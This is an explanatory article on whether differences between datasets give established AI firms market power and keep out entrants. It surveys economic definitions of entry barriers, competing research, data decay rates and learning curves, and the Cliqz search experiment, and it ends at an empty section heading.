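# Data heterogeneity, barriers to entry and market power in AI

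## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In the economics of artificial intelligence, data heterogeneity means differences between datasets, in quality, format, subject, variables or source, that make one a poor replacement for another. Ten million photographs of road signs are a poor replacement for a log of ten million people's searches from last week, and ten million searches from five years ago may be too. Some economists argue that such differences keep new firms out of AI markets and give established firms market power. Others answer that data are cheap, plentiful and often unnecessary. Both sides have good examples, partly because they are considering different data and markets.

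A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by hand. These might be web pages for a language model, labelled scans for a model that looks for tumours, or past loans for one that predicts default. User data are the records people leave when they use a product, such as what they typed, which result they clicked and how long they stayed. Firms can also train models on user data, but these data go first to firms that already have users. Model quality is how well a model performs on cases that were not in its training data. Developers might measure it as the share of new scans the model classifies correctly, or how often the page a searcher wanted appears near the top of the results. Better data usually raise quality, but so do better algorithms, more computing power and better engineers. Much of the dispute is over how much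 of the lead held by an incumbent, a firm already established in a market, comes from its data.

### Market power and barriers to entry

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which cover the EU treaty's ban on abusing a dominant position, define market power as the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level for a period of time, or to keep quantity, quality, variety or innovation below that level. The second part of the definition matters here because many AI products are free. The owner of a free search engine, for example, can exercise market power by letting the results get worse. Market power comes in degrees, but a firm either is or isn't legally dominant in a given market. A firm can therefore draw some market power from its data and still fall well short of dominance.

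Entry normally limits market power. If a firm charges too much, another firm sees the profit and starts selling the same thing for less. A barrier to entry is a lasting obstacle that prevents this. The European Commission accepts that data can be such a barrier, for example when it is unique or non-replicable, or when there are economies of scale and scope in data. A data barrier is therefore possible in EU law, but this does not settle what should count as one.

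Economists have never agreed on a general definition of a barrier to entry. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to Joe Bain and George Stigler. Bain (1956) defined a barrier as an advantage of established sellers that lets them persistently charge more than the competitive price without attracting new firms. Stigler (1968) defined it as a cost of production that an entrant must bear but firms already in the industry do not.

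Bain's and Stigler's definitions can lead to opposite conclusions when data are expensive. Suppose that software for reading a rare kind of medical scan needs a labelled dataset that costs €45 million to build and has no resale value. One firm built it years ago and now earns €90 million as the only seller. If a second firm built its own dataset and entered, competition would lower the price and each firm would earn €40 million. That is less than the dataset costs, so the second firm stays out and hospitals go on paying the monopoly price. The cost of the dataset is a serious barrier under Bain's definition but not a barrier under Stigler's, because the incumbent paid the same €45 million.

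The figures are invented, but their proportions follow a model that *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) uses to compare the two definitions. Demand is Q = 1 − P, production costs nothing, and firms compete by choosing how much to sell. To enter, a firm must pay a sunk cost F, which it cannot recover by leaving. With one incumbent and N entrants, each firm earns 1/(N + 2)² before counting F, so N entrants can all make a profit only if F is smaller than that. A lone incumbent earns 1/4 and each of two firms earns 1/9, the same ratio as 90 to 40. If the dataset had cost €30 million, one firm would have entered but not a second, because three firms would earn only €22.5 million each.

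If the incumbent had instead never paid for its scans, because they piled up as a by-product of an earlier service, Stigler too would find a barrier. But the entrant would still have to spend 45 to earn 40. Schmalensee's main point is that entry depends on what the entrant must spend, regardless of how much the incumbent spent. He concludes that Stigler's definition is not useful for judging whether new firms would force a price back down. That seems right if the aim is to find out whether customers will get a better deal.

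It also matters whether the cost of the dataset is sunk. If an entrant could resell the dataset for what it cost, it would risk little by trying, and the incumbent could not rely on competitors staying out. McAfee and Mialon propose calling Stigler's kind of barrier "economic" and adding an "antitrust" barrier, a cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than if equally costly entry had happened immediately. A dataset that takes three years to collect could easily be an antitrust barrier without being an economic one.

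The choice of definition matters because courts have decided cases on it. In 1984 one US appeals court followed Bain and treated the need for a large capital outlay as a barrier in telecommunications. Two years later another applied Stigler's test to insurance and found no barriers. The Chilean competition-law centre CentroCompetencia notes that people also dispute whether Stigler meant costs that incumbents do not bear now or costs they never bore.

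Arguments about data involve the same choice. *Competition in markets involving data* (2019), by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group, cites Stigler in concluding that data are unlikely to be a barrier. It adds that most successful internet companies started with little or no data, and that data are more a by-product of running a platform than an input needed to create one. Under Stigler's definition, the by-product point weakens the conclusion, because if incumbents got their data free and an entrant now has to buy the equivalent, the entrant bears a cost they did not. To support its conclusion, ICLE also needs the claim that a newcomer today can start without the data, which is true in some markets.

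### The argument that data differences protect incumbents

*How Big Data Confers Market Power to Big Tech* (Santesteban and Longpre, 2020) put data heterogeneity at the centre of the debate. Cristian Santesteban, an economist, and Shayne Longpre, a machine-learning researcher, discuss four applications: targeted advertising, information filtering (choosing which items to show a person), web search and virtual assistants. They argue that in these applications a rival could match or beat the incumbent on design, marketing and engineering and still fail because it lacks the incumbent's data or users. They give five mechanisms that could cause this.

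Data heterogeneity means that small differences in what datasets contain produce large differences in what they are worth. Two files might cover the same million shoppers and differ only in that one also records the date each person last looked at prams. That column may be worth more to a pram seller than everything else in the file.

*Buying Data Over Time* (2021), a paper on when to purchase fresh data, describes concept drift as a change in the process behind the data, which gradually makes a solution built on old data less accurate. For example, what people want when they type a politician's name can change overnight. Santesteban and Longpre infer that a firm needs a continuous stream of data to be a viable competitor.

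Their third and fourth mechanisms concern the quantity of data. They argue that an "information bottleneck" makes each further batch of data valuable, and sometimes more valuable than the last. High sample complexity means that a model needs many examples to reach a given accuracy, and Santesteban and Longpre say these applications need vast amounts of clean, rich data. They derive increasing returns to data from the two mechanisms together. This is the boldest part of their argument, because the more common view is that each extra observation helps less than the one before.

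The fifth mechanism affects customers rather than models. Platform owners control how people interact with their platforms, which lets them personalise features and so makes the platforms harder to leave. Someone whose assistant has recorded three years of their habits has to start over with a new one, even if the new one is just as good.

Santesteban and Longpre conclude that the mechanisms together create a barrier that gives only the largest platforms substantial market power, and that policy should give entrants access to continuous data streams like the incumbents' own. But one of the mechanisms, drift, also works against incumbents, because it makes their old data less useful too. An entrant in a fast-drifting market needs a large enough flow of new logs, but it doesn't need to match twenty years of old ones. Drift therefore protects a firm with many current users but does little for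 one whose main asset is old data.

The argument applies most directly to products that run on records of user behaviour. Recent writers disagree about whether it carries over to generative AI, where developers train language models largely on text that other people wrote. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that dominant technology companies now use data to extend their power across search, advertising, social platforms and cloud services at once, and that regulators miss this by looking at one product at a time. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that data are not currently a barrier to entry in generative AI because data markets are thriving.

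### Four tests for a data advantage

Three years before Santesteban and Longpre, the marketing scholars Lambrecht and Tucker came close to the opposite conclusion in *Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?* (2017). They used a framework from business strategy in which a resource gives a firm a lasting advantage only if it is rare, valuable, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. They found that big data failed to meet at least one of these criteria, and often more, in each of a range of digital businesses. They disclose that the work was funded by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large technology companies.

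On rarity, they point out that people use several services and leave similar traces with each. Many phone apps collect a user's location, some hundreds of times a week. On imitation, they note that one firm's use of data leaves just as much for others, that copying costs almost nothing, and that brokers resell consumer data in bulk. One broker, Acxiom, advertised over 1,600 items of information on each of about 700 million consumers. The US retailer Target became famous for supposedly working out from shopping records which customers were pregnant, but a firm with no shops could buy a frequently updated list of expecting parents from the credit agency Experian.

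Their doubts about the value of large datasets are more interesting. A shoe retailer may show advertisements to people who have visited its website and find that they buy more shoes. These visitors were already more interested in its shoes than the average person, so the retailer cannot tell from any amount of such data whether the advertisements worked. To find out, it has to withhold them from some visitors at random and compare the two groups' purchases, which takes skill more than a large volume of data. The authors report that Google typically ran analyses on random samples of 0.1 percent of its available data.

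On substitutes, they list firms that won without a data advantage. WhatsApp had 55 employees when Facebook bought it for $22 billion. Tinder had no data on past matches when it entered online dating, where one would expect such data to matter a lot. Facebook displaced MySpace, which had the data at the time.

These cases refute the idea that an incumbent with a lot of data is safe. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about particular data in particular markets. Lambrecht and Tucker picked firms that succeeded, so they did not count the firms that failed for lack of data. Most of their winners offered a new kind of product instead of doing the incumbent's data-intensive task better, and none beat Google at general web search. The finding on imitation holds only "where a market for data exists", and some records are not for sale.

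One of their own examples also supports the other side. To show that size matters little, they cite research in which ten ratings from a person predicted that person's taste in films better than extensive descriptive data about the films. This is a good argument against the importance of volume, but it is also a clear example of data heterogeneity. A few records of the right kind predicted better than many of the wrong kind, so an entrant without ratings would be at a disadvantage.

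Data can still give a firm an advantage even if skill is important. *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025) presents a model in which raw data bring diminishing or even negative returns to a firm without good enough AI, much as Lambrecht and Tucker would expect. But when AI improves, the firms with the most data gain the most.

### Three uses of "data heterogeneity"

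The phrase can cause confusion because economists in this debate use it to mean that one dataset cannot substitute for another, while machine-learning researchers usually mean that different holders' data follow different statistical distributions. Two hospitals that fill in identical forms can still have heterogeneous data in the machine-learning sense if one treats mostly children and the other mostly old people. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) similarly proposes treating differences in users' tastes as differences between distributions, then measuring how much one user's data help to predict what another will like.

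In everyday business use, heterogeneous data are just messy data, such as text mixed with video, fields that do not line up, or records of uneven quality. Lambrecht and Tucker treat this messiness as a reason owners of big data are often disappointed with it. They mention healthcare, where firms have strategic reasons to keep data in silos that are hard to integrate.

Data can be heterogeneous in one sense but not another. If two firms hold the same sales records, one in a database and the other as scanned paper, the second firm can remove the difference by paying for conversion. The hospitals' files merge easily, but a model trained on data from children may perform poorly on elderly patients, and reformatting won't fix that. Only a difference that remains after cleaning and conversion, or that costs too much to remove, can support the economic claim.

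### The order of the steps

Krzepicki, Wright and Yun (2020), in *The Impulse to Condemn the Strange*, complain that people in antitrust use both "big data" and "entry barriers" in a "highly casual and superficial manner". In the same issue of the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, Maggiolino and Ferrari (2020) call substitutability the key. But it is hard to look for substitutes before knowing what the data do for the product, so a judgement about a given market starts there and then turns to substitutes. It can stop early if the advantage disappears.

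1. Describe how the incumbent's data differ from what an entrant (a firm trying to get into the market) has or could get, for the product in question.
2. Measure what the difference does to quality. This takes two measurements, because a firm may have plenty of one thing and lack the other. Returns to scale in data are the improvement from more observations of the same kind. Economies of scope in data aggregation are the gain in accuracy from new variables or sources while the number of observations stays fixed.
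3. Work out what closing the gap would cost, in money and in time, and how much of the money would be sunk.
4. Look for substitutes. These include data the entrant can buy or generate, and also products that do not need the data at all, as with Tinder.
5. Ask whether the advantage that remains gives market power. A better product is not enough. The incumbent must be able to raise its price or let quality slip without losing the market.
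6. If it can, design access to the data: which records, for whom, at what price and how often. Where drift is fast, a one-off copy would soon be stale, and an entrant would need a continuing supply.

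## Describing how two firms' data differ

An inventory of two firms' data has to cover one product at a time, because the same file can be valuable for one use and useless for another. The European Commission made a similar inventory in 2018, when Apple bought Shazam, an app that identifies songs. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Apple/Shazam*, a commentary on the case, the Commission assessed Shazam's user data by variety, velocity, volume and value, apparently for the first time. It cleared the deal. The Commission's *Mergers* press release explains that Shazam's data were not unique and that Apple's competitors could still use similar databases.

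Those four words are a little coarse for comparing two firms. The seven dimensions below are easier to put numbers on.

| Dimension | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of observations | Distinct records, after removing copies and near-copies | A thousand photographs of one field are closer to one observation than to a thousand |
| Number of variables | Columns that have values for most records | A new column may repeat an old one, or be blank for the cases that matter |
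| Accuracy and labelling | Error rate in a random sample that experts relabel, for each type of case | A low average can hide many errors in rare cases |
| Subject coverage | Records for each type of case the product will meet | The total includes records on other subjects |
| Format | Share of records that load and join without manual work | Identical forms can hide different definitions |
| Freshness | Age of the records, and how many new ones arrive each month | Age matters a lot for some subjects and hardly at all for others |
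| Legal right to use | Records the firm may use for this product, and until when | A firm may hold data that it has no permission to use |

### Why raw size misleads

Suppose an incumbent and an entrant both want to sell an app that recognises diseases of cassava, a root crop, from photographs. The incumbent has 1,000,000 labelled photographs of plants, of which 1% show cassava. The entrant has 50,000, all of cassava. The incumbent's dataset is twenty times larger, but it has only 10,000 relevant photographs, a fifth as many as the entrant's.

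The other 990,000 photographs are probably useful too, because a model can learn from them what leaves and shadows look like and may then need fewer photographs of cassava. The number of relevant records therefore somewhat understates how much useful data the incumbent has, though the total overstates it greatly.

The entrant's 50,000 may be misleading too. Suppose that diseased leaves look different in the wet and dry seasons, and that farmers will use the app equally in both. If a small set of 100 photographs has 90 from the dry season and 10 from the wet, an analyst can make it resemble real use by giving each dry-season photograph a weight of 5/9 and each wet-season one a weight of 5. But the ten wet-season photographs then account for half of the total weight, so a few unusual ones could distort the result.

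Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 100, and their squares add up to 90 × (5/9)² + 10 × 5², or about 277.8. The effective sample size is 100² / 277.8 = 36. After weighting, the 100 photographs are as useful as 36 photographs taken in the right mix of seasons.

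If the incumbent's 10,000 cassava photographs have the same 90:10 split, their effective size is 3,600. If only 500 of the entrant's 50,000 photographs come from the wet season, the entrant's effective size is 1,980. The incumbent then has the larger effective size because it has 1,000 wet-season photographs and the entrant has 500.

The formula assumes that records are independent and about equally variable in both seasons. It is exact only for simple averages, so for a neural network it is a rough guide. It also can't detect a group that is missing altogether, so it is worth checking coverage before calculating anything. If the entrant had no wet-season photographs, the others would all get equal weight and the formula would return the full 50,000.

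### Labels, formats and missing columns

Average label accuracy can be similarly misleading. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a diseased plant, and the labels are 99% accurate for both healthy and diseased plants. Then 99 diseased plants are correctly labelled "diseased", but so are 99 of the 9,900 healthy plants, incorrectly. Half of the photographs labelled "diseased", which the app most needs to learn from, are therefore mislabelled. A firm with a tenth as many photographs and a plant pathologist to check them might be better off.

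Two databases with the same column headings may look compatible even if one firm counts insect damage as "diseased" and the other does not. A sensible check is to have staff from both firms label the same hundred photographs and measure how often they agree.

A missing column can matter more than any of these differences. Suppose that yellow leaves have two equally common causes, a virus and poor soil, which look identical in photographs. An app that uses only photographs will identify the right cause half the time. With 10,000 photographs, the firm can estimate the virus's share of cases with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of half a percentage point. A million photographs would reduce the standard error to a twentieth of a point, but the app would still be right only half the time.

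Now suppose the entrant also asks farmers whether they fertilised the field, and half of them did. The virus causes 90% of the yellow leaves on fertilised fields and 10% on the others. The app is then right 90% of the time if it guesses "virus" for fertilised fields and "poor soil" for the rest. The entrant could estimate each percentage with a standard error of three percentage points from 200 records, 100 from each kind of field. So 200 records that include fertiliser use are more useful than a million that leave it out.

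Martens (2021), in *An economic perspective on data and platform market power*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre paper, also describes data as a spreadsheet with observations as rows and variables as columns. He adds that a new column does not help if it is highly correlated with the existing ones or unrelated to them. If the app already had data on each field's soil nutrients, the question about fertiliser might add very little. The number of columns is therefore even less informative than the number of rows, and only a test on the product's own task can show which columns matter.

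### How data lose value with age

*Time and the Value of Data*, by Ehsan Valavi and co-authors, expresses a dataset's staleness as a number of records. The method is to train a model on old data, measure its loss (a score for how badly it predicts) on current cases, and then find the amount of current data that gives the same model the same loss. That amount is the old dataset's equivalent size, and dividing it by the actual size gives the dataset's effectiveness. If 50 million old words do as well as 40 million current ones, the old words are 80% effective.

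Researchers tried this on posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, written between 2006 and 2018. They split the text by date, mostly into single months, and trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next word. After roughly seven years, 100 megabytes of text was about as useful for this task as 50 megabytes of current text.

In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) then compared Reddit's subject forums. They fitted an exponential curve, e^(−μt), to effectiveness after t years, where a higher μ means faster decay. The last column below applies their fitted rates to a 100-megabyte dataset.

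| Forum | Decay rate μ per year | Half-life in years | Worth of 100 MB after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.004 | over 100 | 98 MB |
| Movies | 0.026 | 26.5 | 88 MB |
| Technology | 0.054 | 12.8 | 76 MB |
| All of Reddit | 0.084 | 8.2 | 66 MB |
| Politics | 0.151 | 4.6 | 47 MB |
| World news | 0.233 | 3.0 | 31 MB |
| Hockey | 0.245 | 2.8 | 29 MB |

The spread of these half-lives is more useful than any single figure, since they come from one site, one small model and one task, and shouldn't be applied to data such as medical scans. Decay is also less smooth than the curve suggests. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value from 2015 onwards and reached its low point in February 2016, during the US presidential primaries. A firm that measured the text's half-life in 2014 would have greatly overestimated it.

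The theory in *Time and the Value of Data* implies that even an infinite amount of old data may be worth only a limited amount of current data. Even a model that has learned the old distribution perfectly has a loss of H + K on current cases, where H is the unpredictability that no model can remove and K is a penalty for the difference between the old and current distributions. More old data cannot reduce K. A model trained on current data has no such penalty, so with enough records its loss falls below H + K.

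Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model trained on n current records has a loss of 2 + 100/√n, and that using old records instead adds 0.5 to the loss. Old records can then never bring the loss below 2.5, a level that 40,000 current records reach because 100/√40,000 is 0.5. An entrant with 50,000 current records would therefore beat an incumbent with only old ones, even if the incumbent had billions.

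The result also means that a half-life measured for one amount of data does not apply to a very different amount. Larger stocks of old data lose a larger share of their value, so a hundred terabytes should lose value faster than a hundred megabytes.

### When a flow beats a stock

A rough calculation shows that a small stock of new data can be worth more than a large old one when data lose value quickly. Suppose an incumbent has a million records, all ten years old, and an entrant has collected 100,000 a year for the past three years. Discounting each record for its age at the fitted rate and adding up the results gives each stock's value in current records. At the rate for world news, the incumbent's stock is worth about 97,000 current records and the entrant's about 216,000. At the rate for history, the incumbent's is worth about 961,000 and the entrant's about 298,000. The calculation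 probably favors the incumbent slightly, because large stocks lose proportionally more of their value.

Most incumbents are still collecting data. With a steady flow of r records a year, the discounted total levels off at r/μ, however long the firm has been in business. At the world-news rate, this is about 4.3 years' worth of records. An entrant with an equal flow would reach half that total in three years. But an incumbent with ten times as many users as the entrant has ten times the flow, so the entrant does not catch up just by waiting. Valavi and colleagues similarly warn that growing the user base matters more where data perish quickly, which could lead to concentration.

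Old data can even make a model worse, since a firm that trains on everything it has may fit the model to conditions that no longer hold. *Time and the Value of Data* proposes deleting the oldest records as long as the gain in relevance outweighs the loss in size. Deleting half of a dataset helps only if the remaining records are, on average, more than twice as useful as those in the full set. Giving old records less weight would work better in principle, but the right weights are hard to find and change as the firm grows. The paper recommends that small firms build up a stock of data first and rely more on recent data as their inflow increases.

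The inventory should list how much data each firm holds from each year of collection, not just the average age of its records. It should also include how much data each firm now collects per month and how quickly that data becomes less useful, measured on the product itself.

### What a firm may use, and what it can buy

A firm's rights to use data are harder to measure than the number of records it holds. Martens notes that the EU has no general ownership right in data. EU law gives the makers of some databases exclusive rights under restrictive conditions, and gives individuals rights over their personal data, including the rights to move and delete it. Most other control comes from contracts and technical locks. A contract binds only the firms that signed it, so a data holder has no claim against an outsider who benefits from a leak.

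A firm can have exclusive control of data without owning them, provided that nobody else has a close substitute. It can also hold data that it can't use for the product at hand. If the cassava incumbent got half of its photographs from a university under a research-only licence, it has only 5,000 that it can use in a commercial app. The inventory should record that number and the date on which any licence ends.

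Martens also explains why data, unlike wheat of a given grade, are not a homogeneous product that a buyer could get from any seller. Sellers offer data at different levels of detail, and detailed consumer profiles are worth more than coarse ones. Buyers want to inspect data before paying, but once they have seen the data they no longer need to pay. Economists call this the Arrow paradox. Sellers therefore show only a small sample, or an aggregated or anonymised version. Mobile phone operators, for example, sell summaries of how people move around but keep the original records. Google sells targeted advertising instead of selling its consumer data.

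Describing data this way weakens the argument that an entrant can simply buy what it lacks. Brokers sell a great deal of consumer data, as Lambrecht and Tucker noted, but two products called "location data" may differ greatly in detail. If the incumbent has minute-by-minute records of individual journeys and the entrant can buy only daily totals for each district, the inventory should list the entrant's data as daily district totals.

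### Quality, scale, scope and uniqueness

In a 2021 article in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, Marco Iansiti, a Harvard Business School professor and co-author of both Reddit papers, offers a framework for using such a description to assess competition. It considers the quality, scale, scope and uniqueness of data. Quality covers whether data are usable, accurate, relevant and current. Scale covers how much additional records help, how many rare cases the product must handle, and whether learning about one group of users helps with another. Scope covers whether the firm can reuse the data and whether they complement what it already has. Uniqueness depends on whether others can get the data or do as well without them.

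Iansiti discloses that he and Keystone, a consultancy, have worked for Facebook and most other technology platforms, as well as for the US Justice Department and the European Commission. He does not name a funder for the article in the disclosure.

Iansiti applies the framework to three businesses. One of them, Netflix, had over 200 million users and processed petabytes of data a day, but he argues that further viewing data soon stopped improving its recommendations much, and that old viewing data lost relevance. Netflix's data did not keep out Disney, HBO and Apple, and its global market share fell from 29% to 20% in 2020. But Disney brought a century's worth of famous films, and people mostly choose a streaming service for what is on it, so the case is weak evidence about markets where customers buy the prediction itself.

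Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. Most of those miles were uneventful, but a self-driving car has to handle nearly every rare situation, and what it learns in one city often doesn't transfer to another with different weather and traffic rules. Iansiti infers that Waymo's relative advantage can shrink, because it learns less from each new mile while the cost per mile stays about the same. He points to well-funded competitors such as Cruise and Argo AI.

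This seems to me the weakest of the three cases.

 

An entrant must cover the same rare situations before it can sell rides, so entry stays expensive even if Waymo's own progress slows. Among Waymo's competitors, Argo AI closed in 2022 and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. They may have failed for reasons other than data, but they are no longer evidence that entry was easy.

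Iansiti classifies online advertising data by how quickly they go out of date. Age, education and chronic illness change slowly, and advertisers can buy this information from several suppliers. A person's location or intention to buy something is more valuable but may be worthless within hours, so an old stock of such data doesn't protect a firm from competitors. He also cites research on a national clothing retailer in which adding demographic and ad-exposure data brought essentially no improvement. Removing purchases made before each customer first saw the advertisement helped substantially more.

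The argument about stocks of data is convincing, but Santesteban and Longpre were worried about continuous streams. Iansiti answers that fast-changing data may not be exclusive either, citing location, which many phone apps collect. He gives no comparable source for data on what people intend to buy. A search engine learns that someone wants a new boiler when they search for one, but a rival can't learn this by buying data on their location.

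## Measuring what more data of the same kind adds

An inventory might show that an incumbent has ten times as many records as an entrant. How much this matters depends on how much the product improves when its data grow tenfold. Machine-learning researchers measure this with a learning curve, which plots a model's performance against the number of observations in its training data. The algorithm and the variables stay the same, so the curve shows returns to scale in data. A regulator can draw one from a single large dataset by training the same model on random samples of increasing size.

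### How to estimate a learning curve

If S is a random sample of n records, A is the algorithm, and R is the error rate on new cases, the learning curve is

C(n) = the average of R(A(S)) over many random samples S of size n

Yan, Mohr and Viering built *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves, by training 32 types of model on up to 265 datasets. They started with 16 records, made each sample about 9% larger than the last, and averaged the results over 25 splits of the data. The averaging matters because a model trained on a lucky sample of 100 records may beat one trained on an unlucky sample of 200.

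They also warn about data leakage. If a program fills in missing values using the whole dataset before the analyst draws the small samples, the small-sample models benefit from records that a small firm would not have. The curve then makes an entrant's position look better than it is.

Suppose the cassava app misdiagnoses 25% of plants after training on 1,000 photographs, 20% after 2,000 and 16.5% after 4,000. The first doubling cut the error rate by 5 percentage points and the second by 3.5, or 70% as much. If each later doubling also brings 70% of the previous gain, the error rate will fall towards a floor of 25 − 5/(1 − 0.7), or about 8.3%. Many statistical estimates improve at about this rate because their standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records.

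On this curve, the error rate is 14.1% for an entrant with 8,000 photographs and 10.3% for an incumbent with 64,000, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. If both firms then increase their collections eightfold, the gap shrinks to 1.3 points, although the incumbent still has eight times as much data as the entrant.

Extrapolating like this is risky. On 72 carefully selected datasets, Yan and colleagues found that about 15% of curves departed significantly from the usual shape, in which error keeps falling and each extra record helps less than the one before. In about 6% of cases, the error rate rose with more data and had not recovered by the end of the curve. Standard formulas also fitted the irregular curves much worse than the regular ones.

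How often curves were irregular depended heavily on the model. Across all the datasets, 1.5% of curves were irregular with CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, compared with 74% with TabNet, a neural network that may not suit small datasets at its default settings. The researchers did not tune the models, so some of the irregularity might disappear with better settings. An analyst who finds an irregular curve should try another model before drawing conclusions about the data.

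There is also a theoretical reason to expect diminishing returns in the long run. Stone (2025), in *Why bigger training sets must yield diminishing returns*, proves that adding one item to a training set of n items provides at most ½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits of new information. Doubling the training set therefore adds at most half a bit, whether the firm goes from 100 records to 200 or from one million to two million. But this is a limit on information, and accuracy need not rise at the same rate. Yan and colleagues found some curves on which performance suddenly improved after a long stretch of little progress.

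### What the shape means for an entrant

A curve that levels off, like the one for cassava, helps an entrant because it needs only enough data to reach the flatter part. Beyond that point, the incumbent's extra records add little. The cost of getting that much data could still be a barrier if it is high and sunk.

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of data adds the same amount. Returns still diminish, since the second thousand records add as much as the next two thousand, but the gap between two firms depends only on the ratio of their data. An incumbent with eight times as much data as a rival stays three doublings ahead while that ratio holds. Whether this lead matters depends on how much each doubling adds.

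An S-shaped curve is worse for a firm that starts small, because the first records add little. Later records add a lot, and then the gains level off. The entrant may have to run a poor product for years to collect enough data to make it good, and users may not stay that long. A firm with enough money to buy the data it needs to get past the steep part could catch up quickly.

A flat curve means that more data of this kind give no advantage over the range tested. The model may have already learned what it can, or the data may lack a variable it needs, as with the yellow cassava leaves that look the same whatever caused the yellowing. The range tested may also be the flat early part of an S-shaped curve, in which case performance would improve with enough additional data. If another firm does much better on the same cases, the level at which the curve is flat is probably not the limit of what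 is possible.

### When returns need not diminish

Some data that look like more of the same also contain new variables. When a person rates another film on a recommendation site, the rating adds one more observation about the film and new information about the person.

Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, studies this second effect. He accepts that extra observations bring diminishing returns and asks what happens when a firm with very many users adds variables about each user.

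In his model, all variables follow a normal distribution and the correlations between them are random. If the correlations average zero, the expected share of variation that k variables explain is

E[R²ₖ] = k × Var(ρ) × E[1 / (1 − R²ₖ₋₁)]

where Var(ρ) is the variance of the correlations. The last term grows as variables accumulate, so each new variable adds more than the one before. If the variance is 0.01, one variable explains 1% of the variation. A rough calculation from the formula gives about 11% for ten variables and 27% for twenty, so the second ten add more than the first. A new variable helps partly by filtering out irrelevant variation in the variables the firm already has.

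The result depends on the correlations between variables. When they average well above zero, new variables partly repeat old ones, and in Schaefer's simulations the returns to adding variables first diminish and then increase. When the correlations are all nearly equal, returns diminish throughout. The model assumes that the firm has enough users to estimate every correlation exactly, which an entrant would not have.

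Schaefer then tested the idea on a million ratings of 3,701 films by 6,040 people. He retrained a recommendation model as he increased the number of films, each with at least 100 ratings, from 100 to 2,000, and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings. Returns diminished at first and then increased. The number of ratings grew faster than the number of films, but he found that the square root of the number of ratings grew too slowly to explain this pattern.

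Schaefer's earlier work with Geza Sapi used search data from Yahoo. *Learning from Data and Network Effects* found that results for a keyword improved as more users searched for it. The later version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), found that longer histories of individual users made learning across users more efficient. Schaefer describes their evidence as consistent with increasing returns to information about each user. Those returns must eventually slow because at most 100% of searchers can click on a result, so the full curve would be S-shaped.

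Two search engines with the same number of searches could therefore have data of different value. If one has a single search from each of a million people and the other has a hundred searches from each of ten thousand people, only the second engine's data can show how a person's earlier searches help predict their next click.

### Keeping search logs for less time

Privacy rules let economists study what happens when a search engine has less data. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, examined changes in how long search engines kept their logs and found little evidence that shorter retention made searches less accurate. According to Slashdot's *Google, Bing, Yahoo Data Retention Doesn't Improve Search Quality, Study Claims*, they used the analytics firm Hitwise's data on traffic from search sites, covering a period when Bing cut its retention from 18 months to six.

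This is evidence that a large engine does not need a long archive. It is weaker evidence about an entrant, because Bing still had six months of searches from all its users. The change also removed the oldest logs, which are probably the least useful where interests change quickly.

Yahoo's experience suggests the opposite, though this is only the company's own account. eWeek's *Yahoo's Data Retention Move Puts Pressure on Google, Microsoft* reported that Yahoo cut its data retention from 13 months to three. Yahoo later decided to keep logs for 18 months, and ClickZ's *Yahoo Hopes Data Retention Change Will Stop Search Share Bleeding* reported that the company had suggested the short period was making it hard to keep pace with competitors. Yahoo was losing market share at the time and had an obvious reason to blame its privacy policy.

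### An experiment with a small search engine

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz kept its algorithm and index of web pages fixed and varied only the amount of data on past searches.

The researchers started with the searches that users of Cliqz's software in Germany made during one week in April 2020. Cliqz sorted the queries by popularity into five groups, and the researchers drew 1,000 at random from each. The most popular group contained the top 0.2% of queries, each made about 72 times a week on average. The least popular group contained the bottom 75%, each made about once a week.

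Cliqz then produced results for all 5,000 queries at 12 levels of data, from 0.1% of its logs to all of them. To simulate having half the data, it halved the number of recorded clicks on each page for each query and rounded down. For a sample of 493 queries, people rated the quality of results from five of these levels, and from Google and Bing, on a seven-point scale. They did not know which engine had produced the results.

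For the three more popular groups of queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving at about 20% of its data and were about as good as Google's. For the two rarer groups, Cliqz's results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. The rare groups made up 74% of all searches in the data, so a search engine that handles only popular queries well will often disappoint its users.

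A second measure showed the same pattern. The overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's levelled off early for popular queries but kept rising with more data for rare ones. Even for the most popular queries, it reached only about 65%, although raters liked both engines' results equally. Overlap is therefore a poor measure of absolute quality, but it can show whether the curve has flattened.

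Klein and colleagues think they may have underestimated the value of data, because they did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller datasets and because a real small dataset would be noisier. The rounding may have led them to overestimate it. If a page has one recorded click, halving the count and rounding down always deletes that click, whereas deleting half of all clicks at random would keep it half the time. This would exaggerate the loss for rare queries, where many counts are small.

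The experiment shows that more data would have improved Cliqz's results for rare queries, but it doesn't show that those results would have matched Google's. Google may also have a better algorithm for such queries, or a better index. The researchers acknowledge this and conclude that data sharing is necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

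### What Google's data would add to Bing

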